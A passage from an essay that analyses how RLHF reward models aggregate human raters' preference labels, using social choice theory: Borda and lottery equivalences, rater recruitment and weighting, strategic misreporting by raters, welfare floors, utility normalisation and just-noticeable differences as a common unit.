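| Random labeller, or pooled model | 70% | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.04 |
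| Always B | 0% | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.10 |

With only two responses, the pooled model reproduces the 70% share exactly, so the match is obvious. The theorem also covers models that can't reproduce every share:

1. At the best fit, the model's errors cancel out for each feature. If we take the predicted chance of A minus A's share of the labels, multiply it by the difference in the feature, and average over all questions, we get zero.
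2. If the system picks A with probability *p*, a person's expected gain over a coin toss is (*p* − 1/2) times their preference gap. The gap is the sum of their sensitivities times the differences in features.
3. Replacing the predicted chance with the label share on every question therefore changes each person's total by a weighted sum of the zeros from the first step. The label share is also the chance that a randomly drawn labeller picks A.

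Suppose two questions offer the same choice between a gentle and a blunt response, but different raters labelled them. On one question 60% chose the gentle response, and on the other 80% did. The model has to predict the same chance of a gentle choice for both, so it predicts 70%. Each person gains as much on one question as they lose on the other.

The lottery has some appeal as a fair procedure because, like the coin toss in Diamond's medicine example, it gives the losing side a chance. The thirty get the blunt answer 30% of the time, whereas under majority rule they never get it.

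But developers usually train systems in a way that breaks the third assumption. The pooled model scores A 0.85 higher than B. A system that starts out giving both responses equally often will end up giving A 70% of the time only if β, the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting point, is 1. If β is 0.1, the odds of A against B are about 4,800 to 1, so the thirty almost never get the answer they want, and the developer can't defend the result as a fair lottery. Halpern and colleagues call this kind of narrowing preference collapse and note that it can amplify majority views.

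### Who gets the votes

Counting labels equally gives people equal influence only if each person supplies the same number of labels. In the lottery, a person's chance of being drawn equals their share of the labels. If the thirty people each label three times as many comparisons of this kind as each of the seventy, they supply 90 labels for every 70 from the others, and the blunt response wins with 56% of the labels.

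For InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024). In the demographic data, 52.6% were Southeast Asian and 31.6% were white. If all 40 had done the same amount of work, each would have supplied 2.5% of the labels. OpenAI has since let ChatGPT users in 193 countries give feedback, which widens the pool but counts only the people who choose to respond.

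Anthropic's early data was more concentrated, with roughly 20 crowd workers producing about 80% of it, or 4% each on average, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Anthropic assessed these workers mainly on the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the AI, because it expected people who wrote well to judge responses better. It also banned a few people for poor work. Selecting people this way makes sense when hiring expert judges, but it would be a strange way to decide who can vote.

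Label shares can even serve as the weights that Harsanyi's theorem left open. In the divided group, whose members waver, B's average utility is 0.2 higher than A's, but the pooled model puts A ahead. If the seventy supplied 59% of the labels instead of 70%, the model would give B a lead of exactly 0.2. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a developer who already knew people's utilities could reproduce any weighted average of them by choosing each person's share of the labels separately for each question. Their theorem also shows that recruitment sets the weights even when nobody chooses them deliberately.

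A developer could give people equal influence by putting less weight on each label from those who did more comparisons. That requires a record of who gave each label, and the developer would still have to decide whom to recruit.

### Taking the majority's label first

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and train only on the majority's choice. This changes the fitted ranking from Borda to Copeland, which counts majority wins. An option's share of the labels against each rival becomes 100% or 0%, so its average share is the fraction of rivals it beats.

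*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which this changes the winner. Two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green.

| | Labels won | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 1 |
| Blue | 6 | 2 |
| Green | 2 | 0 |

Ordinary pooling ranks red first, although three of the five people like blue best. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) shows that with majority labels, an option that a majority prefers to every rival always comes first. Dong and colleagues report that ordinary fitting also has this property when only one evaluator labels each comparison, though the "majority" on each pair is then a single person.

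Majority labelling counts each vote on a pair equally, but then discards the losing side's votes. The majority's share of the labels grows with the number of raters per pair. If the developer draws raters at random from the hundred, A gets 70% of the final labels with one rater per pair, 78% with three and 84% with five. If all hundred judge the pair, A gets every label. "One vote per label" could therefore describe either picking one rater at random, which sometimes gives the thirty what they want, or following the majority of all hundred, which never does. A developer who appeals to equal votes still has to say which method is fairer.

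### When misreporting pays

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have an incentive to lie, because pooling works like Borda voting. But Wojtowicz and colleagues find that if raters always choose the response they prefer, pooling is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences. Both are right, because they make different assumptions about how the system uses the scores.

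In the colour example, suppose the three people who like blue best falsely say that they prefer green to red. Red's total falls from 7 to 4, green's rises from 2 to 5, and blue wins with 6. If the system always gives the colour with the highest score, the lie gets these three people blue instead of red.

In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, the system answers separate questions, each with two options, and picks each option with the predicted probability. The lie about red and green has the same effect on people's welfare as giving green instead of red 60% of the time when those are the two options. The liars prefer red to green, so this makes them worse off. They also gain nothing on questions about blue, because the labels for those questions haven't changed.

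This protection depends on each rater always giving the same answer to the same comparison. A rater whose honest answers vary can gain influence by always picking the same response. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that such a rater has no best lie, because a bigger exaggeration always helps more. They also assume that each person's share of the labels is fixed in advance. If crowd workers can choose how many comparisons to do, they can gain influence by doing more, without lying.

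Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who waver and who care about what the trained system finally does. They show that a single strategic rater can ruin the result of an existing method by falsely claiming a strong preference about a feature that matters little to any rater. They also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with *k* raters can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best achievable average welfare, which is 1% for a hundred raters. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. Following one person does badly if everyone else disagrees with them, and choosing between two options does badly if nobody likes either.

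Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each rater's sensitivities separately and taking the median for each feature. A rater already above the median can't raise it by exaggerating. But the median also doesn't reflect honest differences in strength of preference. For the hundred raters, it matches the preferences of the seventy no matter how much the thirty care.

Developers usually train systems to strongly favour high-scoring responses, which is closer to the Borda case than to the lottery. So I expect raters who care about the result to have some reason to misreport their preferences, even if those preferences never waver.

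### A weak majority against a strong minority

The main objection to equal votes is that a majority with weak preferences can impose large losses on a minority. Suppose the seventy prefer A by 1 and the thirty prefer B by M. Compared with always giving B, the lottery lowers average utility by 0.14 if M is 3, by 1.6 if M is 10, and by 20.5 if M is 100, even though the labels are the same in all three cases.

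Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, whatever chance each person has of being drawn and however small a fraction we choose, there is some population for which the lottery delivers less than that fraction of the best achievable average utility. The distortion bounds for other methods are finite because they assume a limit on how strongly anyone can feel, and this theorem does not.

A defender of equal votes might reply that measuring these losses assumes a common unit of utility, and that nobody can show the thirty lost more than the seventy gained. That reply is reasonable when the disagreement is about tone, but much less convincing in the college-grant example, where the low-income students plainly have more at stake.

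Another reply is that such cases are rare. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for them in four datasets of human choices. In one, people chose which of two patients should get a kidney, in another, which recipient should get donated food, and in a third, which group to save in trolley problems. The fourth, Community Alignment, contains over 200,000 comparisons of chatbot responses by more than 3,000 people in five countries. The researchers fitted a utility function to each person's choices, then compared the best achievable average utility with that of a lottery in which everyone had the same chance of being drawn.

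| Dataset | Accuracy in predicting a person's other choices | Typical split between majority and minority | Average utility lost under the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 88% | 83–17 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 75% | 80–20 | 26.0% |
| Food donation | 80% | 76–24 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 60% | 70–30 | 41.8% |

The losses are substantial but far from the worst case. People in the kidney and food datasets mostly agreed about which features counted in an option's favour, but disagreed about how much each feature mattered.

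Much of the loss may also come from the lottery's randomness rather than from ignoring strength. Suppose people split 80–20 on a question and everyone cares equally. The best system always gives the majority's answer, while the lottery gives the minority's answer a fifth of the time and so loses 40% of the achievable gain. The same calculation gives losses of 34% to 59% for the typical splits in the table. The actual loss in each of the four datasets is smaller, so randomness alone could account for all of it.

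This is good evidence that equal votes don't always do great harm, but it is weaker evidence about chatbots. In three of the datasets, people were mostly judging how to treat others, so "utility" measures how well the decisions fit their opinions rather than how much they personally gain. The trolley model also predicts choices only slightly better than chance. And all four averages treat the noise in each person's choices as a common unit, the sort of comparison the defence was meant to avoid.

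Averages can also hide serious losses for a few people. In Community Alignment, the lottery, pooling, and even the system with the highest average utility all left some people worse off than a coin toss would have.

### A floor under each person's welfare

To protect these people, Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest maximising average utility while keeping everyone's welfare above a floor. They prove that this is equivalent to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. In Community Alignment, this worked as intended but lowered average utility, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people.

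The table shows how often the system may give A to the hundred raters under three possible forms of the floor, with gains and losses measured against a coin toss.

| Floor for each person | Permitted chance of A if the thirty have a gap of 3 | If they have a gap of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than a coin toss | 50% | 50% |
| Lose at most 5% of their own largest possible gain | 47.5–52.5% | 47.5–52.5% |
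| Lose at most 0.3 units | 20–60% | 20–51% |

The first two floors compare each person's outcome only with other outcomes for the same person, so multiplying the thirty's gap by ten makes no difference. For the same reason, they don't answer the main objection. They protect a high-income customer from an irrelevant paragraph as strictly as they protect a low-income student from missing out on a grant. (With many questions they are less rigid than the table suggests, because people can make up for a loss on one question with a gain on another.)

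The third floor does give more protection to people with more at stake, but only because it assumes that 0.3 units means the same for everyone. A developer who sets a floor like this is again comparing utility between people. Even with the first two floors, the developer needs a common unit to find the highest average among the remaining options.

### A defence of procedure

If we learned that each of the thirty cares fifty times as much as each of the seventy, we could no longer defend pooling on the grounds that it does people the most good, but we could still defend it on the grounds that everyone deserves an equal say. The argument that every label counts equally therefore defends pooling only as a fair procedure, and the lottery theorem supports it only in that sense. The theorem shows that each person's expected welfare is the same under pooling as under the lottery, but not that the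 lottery is good for people overall.

The defence that every label counts equally could become a welfare-economic defence if we assumed that, on every question, the two sides care equally on average. The majority's choice would then always have the higher average utility. But this assumption is about how strongly different people feel, and the labels can't support it.

Counting every label equally can be defended as a procedure only if the raters represent the people who will use the system and each rater has the same influence. The developer should also either keep the lottery's probabilities in training or argue openly for majority rule. OpenAI's 40 contractors were not a sample of ChatGPT's future users, and 20 people produced most of Anthropic's early data, so neither company could have defended its reward model on these grounds.

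## The defence that every rater is put on the same scale

Counting each label as one vote ignores how much raters care. Another defence takes strength into account by rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range before adding them up, which economists call normalisation. We can then do without knowing whether Ben feels more strongly than Ana, as long as we know how large each person's gap between options is compared with their own range. Choices between gambles can show that.

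### Best option 1, worst option 0

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) gave each person's best option a utility of 1 and worst option a utility of 0, used gambles to place the others in between, and added up the results. Ana's and Ben's utilities in the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem were already on this scale, with a perfect answer at 1 and no answer at 0. Ana's utility was 0.8 for the gentle Response A and 0.7 for the blunt Response B, while Ben's was 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. The table shows the total utility of each option for seventy people like Ana and thirty like Ben, using three lists of options.

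| Options on the list | Ana: A, B | Ben: A, B | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 70 | 30 |
| A, B, no answer | 1, 0.875 | 0.11, 1 | 73.3 | 91.3 |
| A, B, no answer, perfect answer | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.9 | 59 | 76 |

With only two options, the gap between them is 1 for every rater, so relative utilitarianism gives the same result as majority rule. Once the list includes "no answer", the strength of each preference also affects the result. The seventy think B is almost as good as A compared with no answer, but the thirty think A is hardly better than no answer.

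Dhillon and Mertens derived this rule, relative utilitarianism, from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. Arrow's independence condition rules out using comparisons with other options to judge how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Dhillon and Mertens therefore dropped the requirement that the collective ranking ignore strength, and proved that only relative utilitarianism satisfies the remaining conditions.

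Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler proof. They start from Harsanyi's weighted sum and ask at what rate a planner would trade one person's chance of getting their best option, rather than their worst, for another person's. Three conditions make the rate one for one:

1. **Separability.** The rate for two people depends only on the preferences of those two. This rules out extra weight for someone because their tastes are unusual.
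2. **Invariance.** The rate stays the same if people change their minds only about redundant options, which everyone agrees are equivalent to some lottery over the others. This rules out giving people less weight because the planner thinks they have bad taste.
3. **Anonymity.** The rule treats everyone alike.

Börgers and Choo's proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. They offer the conditions as a possible description of how planners choose, and say that whether the conditions are morally plausible is irrelevant. The theorem alone therefore gives a developer no moral reason to use the rule.

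Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, make a moral argument for equal weights. They add one condition to Harsanyi's. If two people have opposite preferences between two lotteries, the gap between the lotteries on the 0–1 scale is the same size for both, and everyone else is indifferent, then society must be indifferent too. Equal and opposite gaps cancel in Harsanyi's weighted sum only if the two people's weights are equal, so everyone must have the same weight.

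Karni and Weymark acknowledge that relative utilitarianism treats people "as if they all have the same capacities for achieving well-being" when they may not. Like Robbins, they defend this assumption on ethical grounds. A developer who openly adopts relative utilitarianism on those grounds is therefore making the sort of comparison Robbins allowed.

Both proofs also require that, for each person, some pair of lotteries differs in value for that person and nobody else. No such pair exists for any of the seventy, because they all have the same preferences. Even a hundred raters with different tastes could meet the condition only if they had preferences over at least 101 options. A developer can still use the rule when the condition fails, but the theorems no longer single it out.

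### Equal-variance scaling

The range of a person's scale depends on just two options, and these may be options nobody would seriously consider. Equal-variance scaling uses the whole list, dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation so that everyone's utilities are equally spread out. On the list of four options, Ana's standard deviation is 0.38 and Ben's is 0.45. Her gap between A and B becomes 0.27 and his becomes 1.77, so B wins by 53 to 19.

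The two methods differ more for people with a single strong interest. Suppose Fay likes one response in a hundred and is indifferent between the other 99, while Gus likes fifty and dislikes fifty. On the 0–1 scale, the gap between a response they like and one they don't is 1 for both. If each person's utilities are instead scaled to a variance of 1, the gap is about 10 for Fay and 2 for Gus, because nearly all of Fay's utilities are the same. Equal variance gives everyone the same average squared gap over all pairs of options, so it suits a developer who wants people to have equal influence over the whole list. Equal range gives them equal influence only over the choice between their best and worst options. Neither method measures whether Fay cares more than Gus does.

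### Objections to a common scale

The main objection is that people differ in how much is at stake for them. If the worst answer on the list would bore Hana but put Ben in hospital, rescaling still gives it a utility of 0 for both. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, imagines two people who each have their best option, though one is depressed and the other is happy. Rescaling implies that they are equally well off.

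Sen, Rawls, Hammond and the philosopher James Griffin had criticised the 0–1 rule. Daniel Hausman answered them in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Hausman, 1995). He argued that if a person's welfare is just how fully their preferences are satisfied, and those preferences have a best and a worst point, then the rule is the only correct way to compare people. Two people at the bottom of their rankings have no satisfied preferences, so neither can be worse off than the other. Anyone who thinks one of them is worse off must have something besides preferences in mind, such as pain. Hausman concluded that the critics were right about who is worse off, and that welfare therefore isn't preference satisfaction.

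Weintraub's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note* disputes the claim that the rule is the only option. Even if Hausman is right, a developer can't use his argument to defend rescaling a list of responses. Hausman's scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, and he distinguishes it from one that runs between the best and worst options available. When a rater reads two replies about a brother's debt, neither reply is anywhere near the top or bottom of Hausman's scale.

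The other objection is that adding an option can change everyone's scale. In the first table, adding "no answer" changes the winner from A to B, although nobody wants "no answer" and nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Karni and Weymark admit that this is arguably a defect. In their example, a new option becomes one person's favourite, which shrinks the gaps between that person's other options and leaves everyone else's gaps unchanged.

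One reply is that the new option provides evidence about how strong each person's preference between A and B is. Until we know how each person compares A and B with something else, we can't tell a slight preference from a strong one. But this reply works only for options that provide such evidence, and not for a new favourite that merely stretches one person's scale.

A developer could also fix the ends of the scale in advance. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes the general method as giving a "good" option a utility of 1 and a "bad" one a utility of 0, though these are usually the best and worst options. If the ends are always "perfect answer" and "no answer", new responses can't move them. The developer must then assume that the difference between them matters equally to everyone.

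Rescaling keeps more information about stakes than the main objection suggests. Suppose the college-admissions company asks customers about a varied list of answers. For a high-income customer, an irrelevant paragraph about the Pell Grant makes an answer worse by 0.05 of the distance between the worst answer and the best. For a low-income student, the same paragraph makes it better by 0.8 of that distance. If 80 of every 100 customers have high incomes and the other 20 are low-income students, mentioning the grant produces a total gain of 20 × 0.8 = 16 and a total loss of 80 × 0.05 = 4, so the pooled ratings favour mentioning it. Rescaling hides the stakes only when a person's whole range is unusually large or small. Some people would consider this an advantage, since it stops anyone from getting extra influence just by feeling everything more intensely.

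Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, partly answer the complaint that equal range is an arbitrary choice. They call people's utilities comparable if one kind of change in the situation always adds the same amount to each person's utility. They show that relative utilitarianism, Harsanyi's sum and the Nash rule, which multiplies people's gains together, all meet this definition and differ only in their unit. If people's preferences between gambles are varied enough, every utilitarian ranking that meets the definition is one of these three or a simple combination of them. This leaves few candidates, but choosing between them still takes an economic or moral argument.

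### Ranks as a common scale

When raters always choose the response they prefer, pooling replaces their utilities with rank positions, which is also a normalisation. If Ana and Ben rank the same ten responses without ties, their rank positions are the same ten numbers in a different order, so they have the same range and variance.

Relative utilitarianism uses each person's choices between gambles to set the spacing between options, while ranking makes every step equal. Ana and Ben both put A and B in the middle two places on the list of four options. Ranking turns Ana's gap of 0.1 and Ben's gap of 0.8 into a third of the scale each, so A wins by 70 to 30.

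Hausman objected to measuring how well an option satisfies a person by counting the options they rank above and below it. He argued that there is no fixed way to decide what counts as a separate option, and that the number of options depends on morally irrelevant facts, such as what a person happens to be able to imagine. In a reward model's data, that number depends on which responses a language model happened to write. Supporters of Borda voting have nevertheless offered several reasons for using ranks.

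### Young's axioms

In 1974 the mathematician Peyton Young proved that Borda voting is the only rule for choosing winners that satisfies four conditions, whatever the number of voters and however they rank a fixed list of options:

1. **Neutrality.** The rule treats all options alike.
2. **Consistency.** If two separate groups have any winners in common, those are exactly the winners when the groups vote together.
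3. **Faithfulness.** If there is only one voter, that voter's favourite wins.
4. **Cancellation.** If, for every pair of options, as many voters prefer the first as prefer the second, all the options tie.

In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) calls consistency the central condition and a very strong one. Together with equal treatment of voters and options, consistency allows only rules that give a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking.

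Young's theorem compares people through its cancellation axiom. If Ana slightly prefers A, Ben desperately prefers B, and there are no other options, the axiom requires a tie. The theorem assumes that their preferences cancel out, so it can't justify treating those preferences as equally important.

### Maskin's argument about strength

Maskin tries to show that ranks contain information about the strength of preferences. Suppose a rater's utilities for X, Y and Z are 0, 4 and 10 in an unknown order, with every order equally likely. If the rater ranks Z between X and Y, the gap between X and Y must be 10. If Z is below both, the gap is 6, and if Z is above both, it is 4. An option ranked between two others therefore suggests a larger gap between them.

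This result holds for any three exchangeable utilities, meaning that swapping the options leaves the probabilities unchanged. Maskin thinks this assumption is reasonable when people choose a voting rule long before they know what the options will be. He adds that the result is the only conclusion about strength we can draw without knowing more about the distribution.

He therefore replaces Arrow's independence with a weaker condition. The collective ranking of X and Y may depend on how each person ranks the two and on how many options that person puts between them, but on nothing else. He proves that Borda voting is the only rule that satisfies this modified independence together with six other conditions:

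1. **Wide domain.** The rule works for every combination of strict rankings.
2. **Anonymity.** It treats all voters alike.
3. **Neutrality.** It treats all options alike.
4. **Positive responsiveness.** If X rises relative to Y in some people's rankings, X never falls relative to Y in the collective one. If the two were tied and people have switched from Y to X, X moves ahead.
5. **Ranking consistency.** If several separate groups have the same collective ranking, with no ties, its top option also comes top for all of them together.
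6. **Continuity.** If X is at least as good as Y in a series of cases that get closer and closer to some final case, it is at least as good there too.

The proof assumes a finite list of options and a population so large that each voter is a negligible part. The modified condition isn't enough by itself. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) studies other rules that satisfy it, and Maskin cites one of Gendler's rules that fails only ranking consistency.

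None of Maskin's conditions refers to comparisons between people, but together they make each place in a ranking count equally for everyone. In Arrow's cycle, for example, a rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike must produce a tie, so the two voters who put disarmament one place above cold war exactly cancel out the one who puts it two places below. Maskin describes such comparisons between people as "an emergent property of the joint imposition of the axioms".

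His argument about exchangeable utilities doesn't support that comparison, because it concerns a single person. If we multiply all of Ben's utilities by ten, they are still exchangeable, and an option ranked between two others still suggests a larger gap between those two. But a gap of one place in Ben's ranking may now be a larger difference in utility than a gap of five places in Ana's.

### The argument from ignorance

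Lehtinen, in *A Welfarist Critique of Social Choice Theory*, describes how theorists usually judge voting rules by the conditions they satisfy. We can instead judge them by the total utility they are likely to produce when we know only the rankings. Suppose each rater's utility for each response is an independent random draw, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. With three responses, the expected utilities are 1/4 for the lowest, 1/2 for the middle one and 3/4 for the highest. With *m* responses, the one ranked *k*th from the bottom has an expected utility of *k*/(*m* + 1). Each step up the ranking adds the same expected utility for every rater, so the response with the most Borda points also has the highest expected total utility.

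This proof uses four assumptions:

- a rater's utilities for different responses are independent of one another;
- one rater's utilities tell us nothing about another's;
- all values within the range are equally likely;
- the range is the same for everyone.

The last two matter a lot. In the earlier example with Responses A, B and C, seventy raters rank them A, B, C and thirty rank them B, C, A. The table shows the expected totals, measured from each rater's worst response.

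| Assumption about utilities | Expected total for A | Expected total for B |
|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely, same range for everyone | 35 | 32.5 |
| The same, but with twice the range for the thirty | 35 | 47.5 |
| A few responses far better than the rest | 105 | 80 |
| A few responses far worse than the rest | 105 | 115 |

The last two rows use the same exponential distribution for every rater, with its long tail at the top in one row and at the bottom in the other. Totals in different rows aren't comparable. The tail is at the bottom if people find most responses acceptable and a few awful. In that case, the step up from last place is worth twice as much as the step into first, and B wins because nobody puts it last. We can't infer which row applies from knowing nothing about individual raters.

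A developer who samples responses independently from one language model gets nearly independent draws for each rater, but the model determines their distribution. All values are equally likely only if the model happens to spread its responses evenly between what the rater likes least and what the rater likes most. A model that writes many versions of the same few answers doesn't do this. Raters who share tastes also break the second assumption, because one rater's ranking is then evidence about another's utilities.

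### How sampling changes apparent strength

Ranks measure the gap between A and B by how many sampled responses fall between them, so the measured gap depends partly on the sampler. Maskin's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it applies to a fixed list of options and allows the options in between to affect the result.

Suppose twenty raters prefer gentle advice and eighty prefer blunt advice. Response A is gentle, B is blunt, and D gives the same advice as A after a long preamble. The twenty rank the responses A, D, B, with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. The eighty rank them B, A, D, with utilities of 1, 0.1 and 0. The developer then samples more near-copies of D, which every rater treats as equal to D. The table shows how much the preference of one of the twenty between A and B counts relative to that of one of the eighty.

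| Versions of D | 0–1 scale | Equal variance | Ranks | Winner by ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2 | B |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4 | Tie |
| 9 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 10 | A |

The twenty who prefer A need at least four times as much influence per person to match the eighty who prefer B. With nine versions of D, using ranks gives them ten times as much, because the twenty rank all nine between A and B and the eighty rank none there. A wins 92% of its comparisons with randomly drawn rivals and B wins 80%, so an unrestricted reward model fitted to all pairs would score A higher. If the sampler had instead produced many responses that only the eighty ranked between A and B, the eighty's preference would have appeared stronger.

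The near-copies don't affect the 0–1 scale, since they add no new best or worst response, and they change equal-variance scaling only moderately. A developer who wants to defend a common scale therefore has a better case for relative utilitarianism than for Borda voting. But pooling results in Borda voting, and relative utilitarianism would require asking raters about gambles.

The theorems about Borda voting also assume that every voter ranks every option, whereas most raters see only a few pairs. If a rater judges a single pair, we know nothing about the rest of their scale. Giving the preferred response 1 and the other 0 then amounts to one vote per label. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the Borda result for pairs drawn uniformly at random, but pooling can break Young's and Maskin's consistency conditions when different people see different pairs. In this example, two groups compare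 X and Y only with Z:

| | X beats Z | Y beats Z | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 63 of 90 (70%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | X, Y, Z |
| Second group | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) | X, Y, Z |
| Both together | 72 of 100 (72%) | 78 of 100 (78%) | Y, X, Z |

Each group's own labels rank X first, but the pooled labels rank Y first. Most of X's comparisons come from the first group, which likes Z more than the second group does, so X's comparisons are harder to win.

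Finally, raters compare only responses to the same question, and some questions have higher stakes than others. Suppose two of Ben's questions are on one scale. For the first, a reply that leads him to take a dangerous dose of medicine has a utility of 0, and the safe reply has a utility of 1. For the second, a gentle reply about the debt has a utility of 0.50, and a blunt one has 0.52. If a developer rescales each question separately, both gaps become 1, so the gap between the gentle and blunt replies grows fiftyfold. To put both questions on one scale, the developer would have to ask Ben, for instance, how much extra risk of the dangerous reply he would accept to get the blunt one about the debt.

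## The search for a common unit: choice noise, money and compensation

Rescaling makes everyone's range count equally because someone decides it should. The alternative is to find something outside both people that puts their gains in the same unit, as boiling water can be used to calibrate two thermometers. In 1957 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa wrote that we don't seem to have any such "outside thing" for utility. Caradonna and Raines open their paper with this remark and work out what properties it would need. Economists had already tried two candidates: the smallest difference a person notices, and money.

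### Counting just-noticeable differences

People often miss small differences, such as when two weights are nearly equal. Psychologists call the smallest difference that a person judges correctly at some fixed rate, usually 75% of the time, a just-noticeable difference. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed making it the unit of happiness. He took as a first principle that "just perceivable increments of pleasure" are equal for all pleasures and all people.

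Luce showed in 1956 how to find such a unit in people's choices. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, however many grains are already there, but most people care whether they get one spoonful or five. In Luce's model, a person prefers X to Y only if X's utility exceeds Y's by more than a threshold δ. If we multiply Ana's utilities by ten, we must also multiply her threshold by ten, so the number of thresholds between two options stays the same. Her choices can therefore provide a measure of her preferences that doesn't depend on the scale of her utilities.

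Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, prove that adding up thresholds follows from one main axiom. If a change affects only one person's goods, society prefers it exactly when that person does. Suppose Ana's position improves by just enough for her to notice, and everyone else keeps what they had. Society must then just barely prefer the result. The same holds for Ben, so one threshold of Ana's and one of Ben's raise society's utility by the same amount. This is true whatever other people have, so the amounts add up. The resulting rule divides each person's utility by their threshold and takes the sum. (The proof covers outcomes that differ by whole numbers of thresholds.)

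Argenziano and Gilboa describe their principle as "one person, one jnd" (just noticeable difference). The comparison between people comes from the part of the axiom that makes society ignore any change the affected person can't notice. Without it, a planner could give Ana three times Ben's weight and still follow each person's preference whenever only that person was affected. But a planner might have good reason to care about unnoticed changes, as a doctor does on finding a disease before the patient feels ill.

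The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had reached the same rule in 1975 from a different axiom, that a change is an improvement if at least half of the people prefer it and nobody prefers the opposite. Suppose that, of four people, the first two each gain one threshold and the other two each lose one. If the gains were slightly larger and the losses slightly smaller, people would notice only the gains, so the change would be an improvement. If the gains were slightly smaller and the losses slightly larger, it would be a change for the worse. At exactly one threshold each way, welfare therefore stays the same. It also stays the same if the first and third people then each gain one threshold and the second and fourth each lose one. After both changes, the first person has gained two thresholds, the fourth has lost two, and the others are back where they started. Two thresholds must therefore be worth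 the same to the first person as to the fourth.

Argenziano and Gilboa object that Ng's axiom lets society take a cent from someone who won't notice and give it to someone who will. Ng replies that their own rule allows the same transfer. He also points out that their axiom is convincing only if people care about nothing except their own private goods. If they care about anything else, we would have to hold other people's utilities fixed rather than their goods, and we can't work out how to do that from choices alone. A chatbot that gives everyone the same response has this problem, because the developer can't change Ana's response without changing Ben's.

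### Debreu's scale and the Bradley–Terry unit

A threshold uses a single choice frequency, such as 75%. In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, published in 1958, the economist Gérard Debreu showed how to use all of them. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, list his three conditions, which concern how often one person picks one option over another:

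1. **No gaps.** If the person picks B over A at least 80% of the time and C over A at most 80% of the time, there is some option that they pick over A exactly 80% of the time. The same holds for every other percentage.
2. **The quadruple condition.** If the person picks A over B at least as often as C over D, they also pick A over C at least as often as B over D.
3. **Continuity.** How often the person picks X over Z depends continuously on how often they pick X over Y and Y over Z.

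If these conditions hold, we can assign each option a utility so that the larger the gap between two options, the more consistently the person chooses between them. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Debreu thus obtained cardinal utility without using gambles or assuming a logistic curve. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) associate Patrick Suppes with this general approach, in which utilities represent differences in preference but are still based on choices.

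Debreu's theorem lets us choose the unit of utility separately for each person, so it doesn't compare Ana with Ben. To compare them, we have to add Edgeworth's principle that the utility gap at which Ana chooses the option she prefers 75% of the time equals the gap at which Ben does. Average Bradley–Terry utility uses this principle. The logistic function reaches 75% at a gap of log 3, or about 1.10, so everyone's just-noticeable difference is about 1.10 noise units. When Aouad and colleagues give all users the same noise and average their utilities, they in effect count just-noticeable differences.

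In the divided group, each of the seventy prefers A by 1 noise unit, or 0.91 just-noticeable differences, and each of the thirty prefers B by 3 noise units, or 2.73 just-noticeable differences. B therefore wins by a total of 82 just-noticeable differences to 64. Pooling picks A because it compresses large gaps. Even a developer who fully accepted Edgeworth's principle could use it to defend pooling only when all the gaps are small.

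The method also can't measure how strong a preference is when a person always makes the same choice. Davidson and Marschak quote a psychologists' adage that differences noticed equally often are equal, "unless noticed always or never". A person who always picks 6 cents over 5 cents also always picks $5,000 over nothing. If equal frequencies meant equal gaps, the extra cent would matter as much as the $5,000. In the college example, a student who always chooses the answer about the Pell Grant and a customer who always rejects it would seem to care equally.

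### Finer discrimination and deeper concern

Argenziano and Gilboa argue that counting just-noticeable differences matches widely shared moral judgements. A disabled driver is likely to notice every extra hundred metres between the car and the door, while another driver may not, so the disabled driver should get the nearest parking space. A starving person notices ten cents' worth of bread, but someone who spends $500 a day probably wouldn't notice another dollar.

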